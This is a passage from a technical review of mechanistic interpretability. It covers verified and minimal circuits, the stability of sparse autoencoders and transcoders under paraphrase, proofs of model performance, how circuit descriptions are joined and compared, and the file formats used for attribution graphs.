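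The verified circuits all passed because the search accepted a removal only with a proof. They were about the same size as the sampling-based circuits, but finding one for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. Each guarantee covers only small neighbourhoods of three images. With patched values, the CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so the proofs give little information about which parts matter.

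### Four grades of minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality with a network of six nodes whose output is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. On two binary inputs, the nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

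The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs $x_2$. A circuit here is a set of nodes, and it is faithful if their XOR is also always $x_2$.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the nodes breaks the circuit | All six nodes: $v_1$ is essential, $v_6$ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$, though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does no harm |
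| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $v_1$ |

(Hadad and colleagues give $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.)

The last two circuits in the table share no nodes, yet both match the network on every input, so even a subset-minimal circuit may be one of several. The grades can also rank incomplete circuits above complete ones. In the earlier example of a head A with a backup head B, the pair was the only circuit that was sufficient, necessary, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definition. Here the pair fails even the weakest grade, because removing either head alone doesn't change the output.

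Stronger grades of minimality usually need more calls to the verifier. For a network of 72 filters, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 checks, while guaranteeing local minimality takes up to 2,628. A single pass of 72 checks is enough to guarantee subset-minimality if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The XOR network lacks this property, because $v_1$ is faithful alone but not together with $v_2$.

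Hadad and colleagues prove that the two kinds of robustness together guarantee the property if two conditions hold. The region for patched values must include the region for inputs, and any combination of activations from different inputs must also occur on a single input. The second condition is strict. For example, two neurons whose values always match violate it, because no input gives them different values.

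When the property holds, blocking sets also give a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so it is at least as large as the smallest set of components that includes a member of every known blocking set. On the digit network, some circuits from the single-pass search matched the bound computed from blocking sets of up to three neurons, so they were as small as possible.

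### Sparse stand-ins under paraphrase

Attribution graphs describe a model through transcoders, which only approximate its MLP layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to limit how bad the approximation can get. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to its MLP layer on a region $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{transcoder}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

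where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any single coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), $h$ itself takes the place of $\text{MLP}(h)$. The region is built from a layer's activations on paraphrases of one sentence.

A search for bad points gives a lower bound on the worst error, and the verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds grew in later layers, so the stand-ins do get worse there, and the verifier's loose limits are not the only cause of the increase. For the SAE at layer 1, the proved upper bound was below 1, about as much as paraphrasing changed the residual stream itself.

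The features people read from these stand-ins can also change when the input is reworded. Ladner and Althoff searched for the activations that would most change the 20 strongest features under minor and major paraphrases. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym. In a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence around a target word. The table gives the overlap (Jaccard index) with the original top 20, averaged over layers.

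| Model | SAE, minor | SAE, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | | |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed, and 0.13 means about 5. These are the worst cases the search found, so a typical paraphrase would change fewer features. In the example that Ladner and Althoff describe in detail, the search covered every point between the paraphrases' activations. The point it found might not match the activations of any actual sentence.

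The verifier can also prove that some features will stay in the top 20. It calculates the range of strengths each feature can have within the region. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible strength.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 SAE for GPT-2, penalising the size of the error region a verifier would calculate. The proven bound on the error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. Yet only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to remain in the top 20. That count is hard to interpret because, with so few active features, the top 20 must often include inactive ones.

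Some of the instability comes from the model. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful description of an unstable model should change too. An SAE that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap but explain nothing, so overlap is only informative when δ is also small.

All these limits apply to one layer at a time. A proof can cover a whole model only if every output a block can produce from its region falls inside the region verified for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions are still about five times too small for that.

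### Shorter proofs from better explanations

An explanation can also help prove that a model performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in "50 49 49 49" the 50 gets 53% of the attention, and in "50 40 40 40" it gets nearly all.

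They then proved lower bounds on accuracy in different ways:

| Proof | Use of the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; runs all 16.8 million inputs | about $10^{14}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Separates where the head looks from what it copies | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also treats all much smaller numbers alike | about 2 million | 70.2% |

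The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. Attention takes a weighted average, so a model that is correct on all the simpler inputs built from a sequence's own numbers is also correct on that sequence. Where the explanation doesn't specify what a component does, the proof assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most. Causal scrubbing would instead use values from random inputs.

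These worst-case assumptions weaken the bound, but understanding the model can tighten it. Suppose one part of a model contributes $-10y$ to a score and another contributes $10y$ plus an error between −1 and 1, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Bounding the parts separately gives a lower bound of −11, because it assumes $y = 1$ in the first and $y = 0$ in the second. Someone who knows that the second part is mostly $10y$ can cancel that term against the first part, which raises the lower bound to −1. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy with this trick and 34.9% without it, using about the same amount of computation.

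Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide understanding. But the shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, so length alone is a poor measure of an explanation. A fairer comparison applies the same type of proof to different models. Some of the proofs that assume attention depends on a single direction gave better bounds for models in which this was closer to true. In the clearest case, how well the models fit the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

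The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Each matrix in the attention calculation is close to a much simpler one, but a proof that simplifies them all must assume that their errors combine in the worst way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

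These models had no MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the MLP does its part of the calculation in networks that add numbers on a clock face, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Earlier accounts had treated this part as a black box. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, describes a related attempt to verify networks with mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical behaviour might avoid the problem of accumulating errors.

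### Programs proved on short inputs

*Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, a project that Somani announced in January 2026, applies the logic of translation validation to tiny circuits from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. It works in four steps:

1. Take a pruned circuit for one behaviour, such as closing a quotation, and treat it as a function.
2. Train a small ReLU network to match the circuit on every input in a limited domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small alphabet.
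3. Search for a short Python program built from counters, switches and similar templates.
4. Ask an SMT solver for an input on which the program and the small network disagree.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports that the solver proved a bracket-counting program right for every input in its domain. A program for tracking quotation marks agreed with the circuit on all the examples used to fit or select it, but the solver found a three-token counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. On that input, the circuit predicted a single quotation mark as the next token, while the program predicted a double one.

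The solver's proof is about the small ReLU network, so it applies to the circuit only if the two match on the entire domain. Confirming that match means running the circuit on every input, and its outputs could then be compared directly with the program's, without a solver. Somani accepts that trying every input is enough to compare decisions over a finite list. A solver is more useful for continuous claims, such as robustness to small changes in activations.

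Somani argues for exact claims about small domains rather than verification of a whole language model. He thinks a single program for a transformer would lose the continuous and overlapping structure that the network relies on. He compares the problem to verifying a web browser. Nobody can prove that a browser will never crash, but an engineer can prove that one routine never misuses memory, and that proof is useful by itself. This is a good argument for partial descriptions, though someone still has to show that the inputs that matter fall inside the domain.

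His largest example is a quotation-closing circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. To make a proof feasible, he removed the model's normalisation and replaced selected attention heads with programs that choose positions by fixed rules. He then trained only those heads' value and output matrices. The final circuit runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one program head to the output. His software proved in about 67 seconds that this circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in the domain.

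It also proved that small changes to the circuit's final residual stream can't alter the choice. If the right answer leads by a margin $m$, and $u$ and $u'$ are the directions that produce the two answers' scores, the choice is safe as long as no coordinate changes by as much as

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\|u - u'\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. With a margin of 3 and a total difference of 200, for example, $\rho$ would be 0.015, which is close to the smallest value Somani found. The proof applies only to this rebuilt model, and he makes no claim that the original used the same mechanism.

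### Attention and normalisation

Attention multiplies queries by keys and then attention weights by values, all of which depend on the input. Methods built for linear arithmetic can't handle such products directly, and at GPT-2's width of 768 the formulas become intractable. Layer normalisation adds a square root and a division. Ladner and Althoff note that verifiers can bound the outputs of attention, but the bounds often become too loose to be useful after several layers.

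Somani measured part of this overhead in a model with about 8,000 parameters. With a normalisation step designed to be easy to verify, the solver needed about 113,000 logical statements per connection in the circuit. Removing normalisation cut this to 66,000, and replacing the attention heads with programs cut it to 31,000. In one trained model, the special normalisation prevented the verifier from deciding robustness on 64 of 128 inputs, although the verifier found no wrong answer. Removing normalisation from the larger model raised its loss by only 0.0087, which suggests that models can be designed for verification without losing much performance.

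### What no proof of equal outputs can settle

Even much faster verifiers would not remove a more basic limit. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) define reverse engineering a system as supplying a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes to the system that would produce that behaviour. They prove that no algorithm can produce such a program for every system. Their proof uses Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute.

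This theorem concerns arbitrary systems with no fixed limit on input length. GPT-2 takes at most 1,024 tokens in one pass, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. The amount of computation required is a bigger obstacle than the theorem, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ prompts of just four tokens.

Gurushankar and Grover also point out that a description can match a system's inputs and outputs without matching how the system computes them. In Somani's experiment, for example, the original model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts after he removed the two attention heads that programs would later replace. The model therefore had another way to reach the answer, which his proof about the circuit doesn't cover.

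*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that require a description to match the network approximately at each step as well as at the end, and applies them to a transformer trained to solve logic puzzles. The steps matter because a program can produce the same outputs as a circuit through different steps. For example, on texts where each token has at most one earlier copy, a proof of equal outputs could certify Zhou and colleagues' three-step `induct` program as a description of an ideal two-step induction circuit. A proof about the mechanism would also have to cover interventions, such as swapping the previous tokens stored at two positions.

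## Joining and comparing descriptions

Circuit descriptions need something like a linker, because researchers describe one behaviour at a time and the same components appear in several behaviours. Programmers usually compile a large program in separate modules, which a linker then joins. Each module lists the names it defines and the names it uses from elsewhere. The linker matches each name used to its definition or reports an error.

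### What a join has to check

Suppose one description covers the heads in the indirect-object circuit that detect a repeated name, and another covers the heads that use this signal to suppress the name. Software that joined them would have to check four things:

- **Interface.** The suppressing heads must read the signal from the layer, position and direction where the detecting heads write it.
- **Domain.** The joint claim covers only inputs on which both descriptions hold. If researchers tested the detector on sentences with two names and the suppressor on sentences with three, they have no evidence about the pair.
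- **Units.** If the detector writes 1 for a repeated name and the suppressor expects 3, the joined circuit will suppress too weakly.
- **Non-interference.** Neither part may change the other's variables except through the interface.

A linker gives each module's variables their own addresses, so modules normally don't interfere with one another, but nothing guarantees this separation in a neural network.

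### Shared neurons and backup heads

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) defines circuit superposition as subnetworks sharing parameters or, more generally, having non-orthogonal parameter vectors. Giving every circuit its own parameters would severely limit how many circuits fit in a network, so some sharing seems likely.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates what sharing costs, using a network built by hand. It holds $T$ small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, in layers of $D$ neurons, and at most $z$ circuits are active on any input. Each circuit neuron uses several network neurons, and no two neurons from different circuits have more than one of these in common. Even so, active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the leak returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. For the average error to stay below the signal,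 this quantity must be small:

$$\sqrt{\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}.$$

With 1,000 neurons per layer, 10 neurons per circuit in each layer and two circuits active at a time, it is 0.2 for 200 circuits and 0.4 for 800. The total number of circuits matters because the weights of inactive circuits remain in the network. A description of one circuit can therefore be correct and still omit noise from hundreds of others. The largest errors first appear in the second layer, so an experiment on a one-layer model would miss them.

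The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can compute grows only with roughly the square of the width. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct "error correction" layers that clean up noise and let a network emulate circuits much wider than itself at any polynomial depth. If trained networks contain anything similar, some neurons serve many circuits, and a linker would have to treat those neurons as a shared library.

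Backup heads interfere in another way, because what they do depends on whether other heads are working. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect. Testing one head at a time tends to miss this dependence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared how well two rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small picked out eight known backups. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much each one's importance grew after removing three name movers scored 0.94.

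*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces apparent self-repair to heads that already oppose the main ones in the intact model, so the dependence exists before any ablation. The paper identifies seven of these opposing heads in the indirect-object circuit, and their effect varies with how much of the main signal an experimenter removes. On this account, a description of the name movers should list the opposing heads as part of its interface, even for readers who don't plan to ablate anything.

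### How errors add up

Suppose three descriptions cover successive steps of a computation, and each matches the network on 90% of inputs. All three then match on at least 70% of inputs. The figure is exactly 70% if no two descriptions fail on the same input, $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ if the failures are independent, and 90% if all three fail on the same inputs.

The guaranteed agreement for a whole description is 100% minus the sum of its parts' failure rates. A description with a separate part for each of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit would need every part to match on about 99.6% of inputs to guarantee 90% overall. This calculation works only if researchers measure all the parts on the same distribution of inputs.

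For parts that output real numbers, the size of each error matters too. Let the network compute $f_1$ and then $f_2$, and let the descriptions be $g_1$ and $g_2$, with errors of at most $d_1$ and $d_2$. Suppose also that $f_2$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most $L$ times as much. Then

$$|f_2(f_1(x)) - g_2(g_1(x))| \le \underbrace{|f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(g_1(x))|}_{\text{at most } L d_1} + \underbrace{|f_2(g_1(x)) - g_2(g_1(x))|}_{\text{at most } d_2}.$$

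The total error is at most $L d_1 + d_2$. For ten parts in a row, each with an error of 0.01, the total is at most 0.1 if every $L$ is 1, about 0.02 if every $L$ is 0.5, and 10.23 if every $L$ is 2. The bound $d_2$ must also hold on the values that $g_1$ produces, which the network itself may never produce. For a similar reason, Ladner and Althoff's per-layer certificates could not yet cover a whole model.

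Descriptions can also be stacked, as when a line of RASP summarises features that in turn summarise weights. An exact abstraction of an exact abstraction is itself exact. Stacking approximate descriptions requires an error measure for which the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, and the popular KL divergence lacks this property. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show this with two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. When both machines are at their highest setting, removing one machine's influence from the model gives a divergence of 0.22, and then removing the other's gives a further divergence of 0.39. The divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, which exceeds the sum of 0.61.

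They also prove that each step's divergence can be arbitrarily small while the total is arbitrarily large. With their own measure, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, which is less than the sum. Huang and colleagues used a KL divergence to prune their D-RASP programs, and Bushnaq and colleagues reported one for their weight components. Those numbers are useful for a single comparison, but they can't be added along a chain of descriptions.

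### Merging circuits for string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried the simplest way to join two circuits, keeping every neuron that belongs to either one. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten string operations. Among these, `copy` returns the string unchanged, `echo` repeats its last symbol, `repeat` writes the whole string twice, and `swap` exchanges the first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned which neuron activations to keep and replaced the others with averages. The same method recovered every neuron in four programs compiled with Tracr.

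The `repeat` circuit could also perform `copy`, but the `copy` circuit could not perform `repeat`, even though `repeat` in code is just `copy` called twice. Neuron overlap was also a poor guide to function. The circuits for `reverse`, `swap` and `shift` (which moves the first symbol to the end) shared more neurons than most pairs of circuits, yet they transferred to other tasks less well than the rest.

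Merging circuits had mixed results:

| Circuits merged | Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repeat` and `reverse` | `echo` | Neither can do it | 78% |
| `repeat` and `reverse` | `copy` | 90% and 0% | 80% |
| `swap` and `reverse` | `reverse` | 27% and 96% | 45% |

Mondorf and colleagues take the new ability in the top row as a sign of some modularity. But the full network can already echo, and a merged circuit contains more of that network, so the 78% means little without a comparison score from adding the same number of random neurons. The bottom row is more informative because accuracy falls by half even though the merged circuit contains everything the `reverse` circuit needs.

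The added neurons may not be the only cause. A merged circuit needs constants to replace the neurons it leaves out, and the researchers used averages from the first circuit of the pair, so the `reverse` circuit ran with averages from `swap`. They note that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it excludes as well as what it includes, so the replacement values belong in its interface.

### Dividing the inputs between descriptions

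Two descriptions of the same component may be right on different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) joins such descriptions by assigning each to a region of inputs. For example, in a combined model, the network might compute $X + Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, and $Y + Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and used distributed alignment search to look for partial sums at each layer. The model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only the total remained by layer 11. In between, no partial sum fitted every input, though $X + Y$ fitted best, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

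For each candidate, Pîslar and colleagues recorded which pairs of inputs passed an interchange intervention. A greedy search then assigned each candidate as many inputs as it could explain at a chosen accuracy. The leftover inputs went to a trivial model, in which the network computes the whole answer at once. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

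The clearest numbers come from a second task, working out the truth value of expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, when every intervention had to succeed, single descriptions covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of interventions had to succeed, every description, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so the lower threshold alone would not show the difference.

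The search produces a list of inputs for each description, so someone still has to find a rule that describes what the inputs on each list have in common. The combined model's score also covers only swaps between inputs on the same list. If the base and source inputs come from different lists, their descriptions may not share a variable to swap.

### Diagrams that compose by construction

Category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, offers a notation in which every permitted join has a defined meaning. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, write models as string diagrams. Boxes stand for processes and wires for variables, and two boxes can connect only through a wire of the same type. A separate map, written $[\![\cdot]\!]$, gives each wire a set of values and each box a function. It must respect joining:

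$$[\![g \circ f]\!] = [\![g]\!] \circ [\![f]\!].$$

Here $g \circ f$ means "do $f$, then $g$". Joining two boxes and then looking up the meaning of the result gives the same answer as looking up each box's meaning and joining the meanings. A similar rule covers boxes placed side by side.

The induction circuit could be drawn as two boxes joined by a wire. The first box fetches each position's previous token, the wire carries those tokens, and the second box matches them against the current token. The diagram also allows some reasoning without numbers. For example, if no path of wires leads from an input to an output, the input can't affect that output.

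Tull and colleagues draw decision trees, linear models, recurrent networks, causal models, quantum models and transformers with a fixed input length in this notation. They note that a transformer's attention heads usually have no interpretation to begin with, so a diagram of the transformer is not yet an explanation. The types also help little at that level, because every head in GPT-2 small reads and writes the same 768 numbers and the notation would therefore allow almost any connection. More useful types, such as "previous token", have to come from an alignment map.

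Later work applies the same mathematics to causal abstraction. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, discuss how circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders fit into such a framework. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull add a stricter condition that suits a linker. Ordinary causal abstraction compares whole models under interventions. Their component-level version requires each high-level component $c$ to match its own piece of the low-level model, $\pi(c)$:

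$$c \circ \tau = \tau \circ \pi(c),$$

where $\tau$ translates low-level values into high-level ones. If two neighbouring components pass this test and use the same translation on the wire between them, the joined pair passes too. Lorenz and Tull also take first steps towards explaining quantum circuits with classical causal models.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) ask for explanations detailed enough to reconstruct each component. This rules out labels such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every component and explain nothing. Because exact reconstruction is rarely possible, they allow each component an error of up to $\varepsilon$. They say that reconstructing the components necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole, but when $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the errors can grow from one component to the next,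 as in the Lipschitz calculation.

They also propose choosing the shortest faithful description, counting both the wiring and the parts. Splitting a component produces simpler parts but adds wires, so the best description stops splitting when the extra wires would add more length than the simpler parts remove. The proposal is purely theoretical so far. Most of the categorical work likewise reorganises existing definitions and architectures, and has not yet made circuits in trained language models easier to join.

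### Three ways to be the same

A library of descriptions would also need to recognise duplicates, which depends on what counts as the same. Consider two programs for adding three numbers:

$$P = X + Y,\quad \text{output} = P + Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad P = Y + Z,\quad \text{output} = X + P.$$

The two programs give the same output on every input, but their causal structures differ. Inserting the value of $P$ from a run on (5, 1, 1) into a run on (1, 1, 1) changes $P$ to 6 and the output to 7 in the program on the left. In the program on the right, $P$ stays at 2 and the output is 3.

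Two networks can also share a causal structure but implement it differently. One might store $X + Y$ in a single neuron, while another encodes it along a direction in the residual stream. Swapping the value of $X + Y$ has the same effect in both, but only if each network has its own alignment map.

| Kind of sameness | What must match | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers on every input in the domain | Replacing one program with another |
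| Causal structure | Answers after corresponding interventions too | Predicting what an edit will do |
| Implementation | Where and how the network stores each variable | Making the edit |

Both descriptions can be true of the same network even though their causal structures differ. For example, a network that adds all three numbers at once satisfies both.

### Comparing networks without describing them

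In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask whether two networks work the same way when nobody has yet described either. Their definitions build on causal abstraction:

- A **circuit** is a causal model with real-valued variables that reproduces the network's output exactly on a task. It need not be small, so the whole network in one box counts.
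- An **interpretation** is a causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose output stays within a stated error of the circuit's. Its variables may be symbols.
- An **implementation** of an interpretation is any circuit, on a given set of variables, that the interpretation describes under the permitted alignment maps.

Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent, to within $\varepsilon$, if every implementation of one lies within $\varepsilon$ of some implementation of the other.

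The level of detail has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, any two networks with equal outputs would count as equivalent, because someone could describe each as a single box containing the whole function. Sun and Toneva prove this. They also show that a larger network could run both networks in parallel and average their outputs, so that both would correctly describe the larger network.

Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

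1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. These variants should share the original's interpretation.
2. Check whether a variant of network 1 has internal activations closer to another variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, and back.
3. Do the same starting from network 2.
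4. Repeat $n$ times and let $s$ be the number of checks in which the variant of the same network was closer. The score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, each check is a coin flip, $s$ is about $n$, and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and congruity is 0. If they are closer in 17 of the 20 checks from ten repetitions, congruity is 0.3.

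### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems connect the distance between activations, $d_{\text{repr}}$, to the distance between interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$. With the smaller error terms gathered into $e$ and $e'$, they state that

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e}{\text{Lip}(\rho) + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e'.$$

$\text{Lip}(\rho)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from a circuit to its layer-by-layer activations. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure interpretive compression, Sun and Toneva's name for how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. A vague interpretation fits many different circuits, so its compression is high.

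The lower bound means that very different activations imply different interpretations, provided the error terms are small. The upper bound is less useful. If $d_{\text{repr}}$ is 0.5, both error terms are 0.1, and $\text{Lip}(\rho)$, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are all 1, the distance between interpretations lies between 0.2 and 2.6. Even identical activations would leave an upper bound of 2.1. Similar activations are therefore good evidence of a shared interpretation only when the interpretations are detailed enough to exclude most circuits. A third theorem gives a lower bound on how often variants of the same network should be closer, which links these distances to the congruity score.

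### Testing congruity

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose programs were known. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They compiled the programs and trained 100 varied transformers to implement each one, all with at least 96% accuracy. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs and 0.01 between those with sorting programs and those with the other two, so the score also reflected partial similarity. Comparing outputs would not have separated the networks in this way, because all 600 did the same task accurately.

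The next experiment used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Earlier studies had found one circuit shared by GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one shared across Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. If the high congruity within Pythia reflects a shared mechanism, researchers could study the 160-million-parameter model and apply the result to the one with 2.8 billion.

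However, models in the same family also share training data and architecture, which could make their activations similar even if they use different mechanisms for this task. Comparing two models from the same family that are known to use different mechanisms would be a better test. Some of the smaller Pythia models also matched GPT-2 models more closely than expected, and the researchers could only guess why.

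The last experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: ordinary next-token prediction, and labelling parts of speech from examples in the prompt. Congruity was 0.48 over all predicted tokens. It was no different for articles and prepositions, but significantly higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend more on grammar. This is consistent with GPT-2 reusing some grammatical mechanisms across the two tasks, but the score doesn't show which ones. Someone would still have to find the shared circuit and describe it.

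## File formats, libraries and benchmarks

No linker for circuits exists yet, but researchers already exchange several kinds of file that a linker could read. Attribution graphs are the easiest to find. Anthropic (2025) released open-source software for computing them in May 2025, and the website Neuronpedia lets users test a graph by changing the activations of its nodes or supernodes. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site by mid-June 2025. Researchers at other organisations had also uploaded their own graphs.

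### What an attribution graph file contains

*circuit-tracer* can write two files for a prompt. One holds the raw graph in PyTorch's own format. The other holds a pruned graph as JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the required fields of the JSON file:

- the prompt, its tokens, a name for the graph and a model ID such as `gemma-2-2b`
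- for each node, its layer, token position, feature number, type and label
- for each edge, its source, target and weight

Optional fields hold the features' activations, the pruning settings, the software version and the transcoders' addresses. Supernodes are stored only in the web page's saved state.

The schema has no field for the exact version of the model's weights, the inputs on which the graph should hold, or a test and its score. Researchers could add such fields, because the schema doesn't forbid them, but other people's software would have no agreed way to read them. Any string is a valid label, and an edge can point to a node that doesn't exist. The schema also has no field for a feature's bias or threshold, so nobody can use the file alone to recalculate why a feature was active.

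The format has begun to cover attention. Neuronpedia now supports graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with a new type of attention node, which the research group OpenMOSS developed. Each attention node can list the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to it.

### Dictionaries, edge lists and scripts

The feature numbers in a graph refer to entries in a transcoder's dictionary, so the transcoder is part of the description. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and Anthropic hasn't released its training software. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open library that trains them, uses a language model to label their features, and passes the result to *circuit-tracer*. They trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores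 of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2. Someone who trains a second dictionary for the same model will get different features with different numbers, so two graphs are hard to compare node by node unless both use the same dictionary.

Circuit-discovery software produces a simpler output, a list of connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which each entry names a node or an edge and gives it either a true/false value or an importance score. It also describes a format for claims about where a network stores a variable. This second format contains a function that translates activations into features, the function's inverse, and the indices of the features that hold the variable. A Python script can select the token positions. Together, these files make up an alignment map, but the high-level model that contains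 the variable is in the benchmark's own code.

Researchers write scripts to intervene on a network, using libraries such as TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene. TransformerLens gives each activation a fixed name, and the script attaches a function that reads or changes it. With nnsight, the script refers to the modules of the original PyTorch model. pyvene lets the user list interventions in a configuration, separate from the code that runs them, so it comes closest to an exchange format. The same activation can have different names in different libraries. The output of the sixth MLP in GPT-2 is `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` in TransformerLens, but in the Hugging Face version it is the output of `transformer.h.5.mlp`.

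None of these formats covers a whole claim:

| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Active features, labels and edge weights on one prompt | Weight version, domain, tests and scores |
| Transcoder dictionary | The directions that each feature reads and writes | What the features mean, unless someone adds labels |
| Edge list | Membership of the circuit, or importance | What any component does |
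| Translation function and feature numbers | The location of a variable | The algorithm that uses the variable |
| Intervention script | The steps of an experiment | The claim that the experiment tests |

### Benchmarks with known answers

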